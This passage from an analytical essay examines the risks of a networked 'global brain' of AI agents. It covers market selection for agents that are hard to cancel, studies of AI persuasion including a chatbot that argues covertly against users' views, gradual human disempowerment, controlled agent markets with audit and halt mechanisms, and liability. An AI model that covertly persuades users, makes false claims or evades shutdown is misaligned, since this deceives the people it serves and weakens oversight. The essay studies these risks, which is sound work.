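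Selection can also work through customers. Suppose 1 per cent of the agents in use are slightly harder to cancel than the rest, and their number grows by 5 per cent a week while the number of other agents stays the same. They would make up about 11 per cent of all agents after one year and 62 per cent after two, without any agent trying to survive. The market selects for whatever keeps people paying, which can differ from the usefulness Heylighen assumes it selects for. The partnership he hopes for depends on keeping the two closely aligned.

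### Fewer options and slow dependence

Schneider is more worried about what people would lose, even in a system that works well. Parts lose options when they form a whole, and this loss, called "dissolvence", applies to societies as well as cells. People who join a community can no longer do everything they could have done alone, but the group handles information more efficiently. Schneider thinks a global brain might go through this cycle repeatedly, either because its designers want efficiency or because complex systems tend that way.

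Losing options can help people. If ten drivers can each choose either side of the road, there are 1,024 possible arrangements. A traffic law reduces these to two, with everyone on the left or everyone on the right. Each driver gives up a choice but can travel quickly without a head-on collision. A country can also change the rule, as Sweden did in 1967. Whether dissolvence harms people therefore depends on which options they lose and whether they can get them back.

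Schneider fears that people will lose important things too gradually to object. She compares them to the frog in the saying, which stays in slowly heating water until it dies. People trust chatbots even though the chatbots make things up. They also tell chatbots private details and treat them as companions. Companies can use what they learned from social media to hold users' attention and shape their beliefs. She expects people to think less for themselves, spend less time with one another and become easier to influence. She acknowledges that a global brain could also do good, for example by warning of natural disasters.

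### How far AI can change people's minds

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other part of this fear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues in written conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after eight more hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said.

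The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion depended strongly on how many checkable claims the persuader made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very bad at noticing which persuaders had made more false claims.

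In another of the experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

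These were open attempts at persuasion, in sessions that people were paid to attend. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing Schneider's fear in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

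This result counts against the idea that a chatbot can greatly change its users' politics without their noticing. The effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it could be different for a subject that came up daily. Even a small effect could matter at scale. If a company's chatbot had a billion users and shifted opinion in each group of them by 1 percentage point, ten million people would change sides. But rival chatbots, newspapers and friends would influence users in other directions.

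*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of real-world persuasion on the scale of the laboratory studies, though campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use the technology. This absence of evidence is weaker evidence than the experiment by Velez and colleagues because covert campaigns are hard to detect, but a large effect on elections would be difficult to hide.

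People can be persuaded without losing their freedom. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A person who changes her mind about a tax after reading good evidence still controls her opinions. The distinction becomes less clear when an AI gives her 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, about the average in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and she has no time to check them.

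Disclosing a chatbot's purpose makes it slightly less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 British policy issues on which AI was known to be persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label alone made little difference. A rule requiring this disclosure would restrain honest companies, but people running covert campaigns would ignore it.

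None of these studies tested whether people come to depend on AI companions or stop making decisions for themselves. An eight-week experiment on one policy can't rule out a change in habits over ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if everyone had access to the best persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could decide which causes it argues for.

### Losing influence without a takeover

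People could keep their own opinions and still lose the power to act on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI seizing control or disobeying its owner. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, buying and striking. The systems also depend on people's work, so even a selfish ruler or employer has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

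A clinic illustrates the second reason. Suppose it costs a government £10 million and keeps workers healthy enough to pay an extra £12 million in tax. Even a government that cares nothing for its citizens gains by opening it. If AI takes over most of the work and the patients' extra tax falls to £3 million, the government loses £7 million on the clinic and will pay for it only if it cares about the patients or fears them.

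Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to replace people with AI, because those that don't will fall behind. Workers would then have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. A ruler with automated police would not have to worry that officers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The damage that harmful ideologies do to their own followers has usually limited their spread, but an ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves would not need healthy followers.

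Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can be relied on to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living just when it no longer needed their taxes. The companies could also use their new wealth to influence the state.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Spencer thought that society existed for the benefit of its members. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, society benefited its members partly because it could not run without them.

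Their best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Researchers dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that it generally did not. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that it had done so since the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits that had gone to foreign companies. On their reading, the effect of oil depends on who receives the money, which fits the argument about AI. But oil-rich Norway remains a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

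Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument that people who lose their work will lose their power. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. They vote in large numbers, own property, and have children who want them looked after, and most workers expect to be old one day. People without jobs could keep similar forms of influence. However, pensioners receive money that other people earn, and nobody has seen a state in which hardly anyone works.

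Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out conflict. He says its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He suggests the biggest upheaval might come before advanced AI arrives, as people react to the prospect of it.

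This correction is good but a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that the same pressures would weaken the means of resistance. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed writers. Jedlička is probably right that people can change the outcome if they resist while others still need their work, but a strike would accomplish much less once nobody needs them.

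### Rules for a network that nobody runs

Aligning one AI model, so that it does what its user or developer intends, would not prevent this kind of loss. For example, fifty farms might share an underground water reserve, each with an AI agent that pumps as much as its crops need, exactly as instructed. The wells could run dry even though inspecting any single agent would reveal no fault. Schneider's AI megasystems raise the same problem.

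Evans and his co-authors doubt that the usual method of training AI, in which people approve or correct its answers, can work for billions of agents. They compare it to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment," in which agents would have roles like those in human societies, with protocols for delegating tasks and checking results. A court, for example, can function with a different judge next year because everyone knows what a judge may and may not do. Governments would also need AI of their own, since officials with spreadsheets could not uncover collusion among AI trading systems.

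A role works only if somebody enforces it. A judge who takes bribes can lose the job and go to prison, but a banned agent might come back as a new copy under another name. Auditors that run on the same model will also tend to miss the same violations.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with enforcement more directly. It starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, which together might be able to do almost anything a person can, although no single agent could. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets, wholly or partly sealed off from the ordinary economy. These markets would keep records for auditors, track agents' reputations and have ways to halt trading when something went wrong. This would provide a shared point at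 which agents could be stopped, which AI services on the open Internet usually lack.

Reputation deters cheating only if an agent can't easily discard it. Suppose an agent could make £200 for its owner by cheating, but would then lose £1,000 of future business. Cheating would lose the owner money, unless the owner could register the agent again under a new name for £5. Identities therefore have to be expensive to replace, or tied to a person or company that is liable for the agent's misconduct.

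It is harder to explain why anyone would join a sealed market, which is safer but less useful because customers want agents that can book real flights and pay real suppliers. Each connection to the outside economy makes the market more useful but also lets more harm out. If an unregulated market is cheaper, agents' owners will go there unless governments close it or large customers refuse to use it. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect the companies that profit from agents to lobby against such restrictions. Controlled markets are still worth building because they deal with failures that no test of a single model would reveal, but they can't by themselves make institutions keep serving people they no longer need.

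### Who would be responsible

In the simplest cases, it is clear who is liable when an AI system causes harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Makers can be liable too. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

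Both approaches need an identifiable company or a defect. In the farm example, nobody's agent was defective. In a chain of agents from several companies, each company could show that its agent followed instructions, and the victim might never learn which agents took part. Blaming the network would not help either, because it is not the kind of organised group that List thinks can bear responsibility. It has no common way to make decisions and no bank account from which to pay compensation.

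Courts have dealt with a similar gap before. Some women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but decades later they could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company liable in proportion to its share of the market. Lawmakers could require companies that run agents to pay into a common fund. The comparison is imperfect because the pills were all alike, whereas one careless company's agents might cause most of the damage. Insurers could correct for this by charging more for agents with poor records.

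An agent that paid for its own computing power and had no owner would be the hardest to deal with, because there would be nobody to sue. Heylighen also fears that this kind of agent might evolve values that conflict with human ones. Governments could reduce both problems by letting data centres run an agent only if a named person or company had accepted liability for it and could switch it off.
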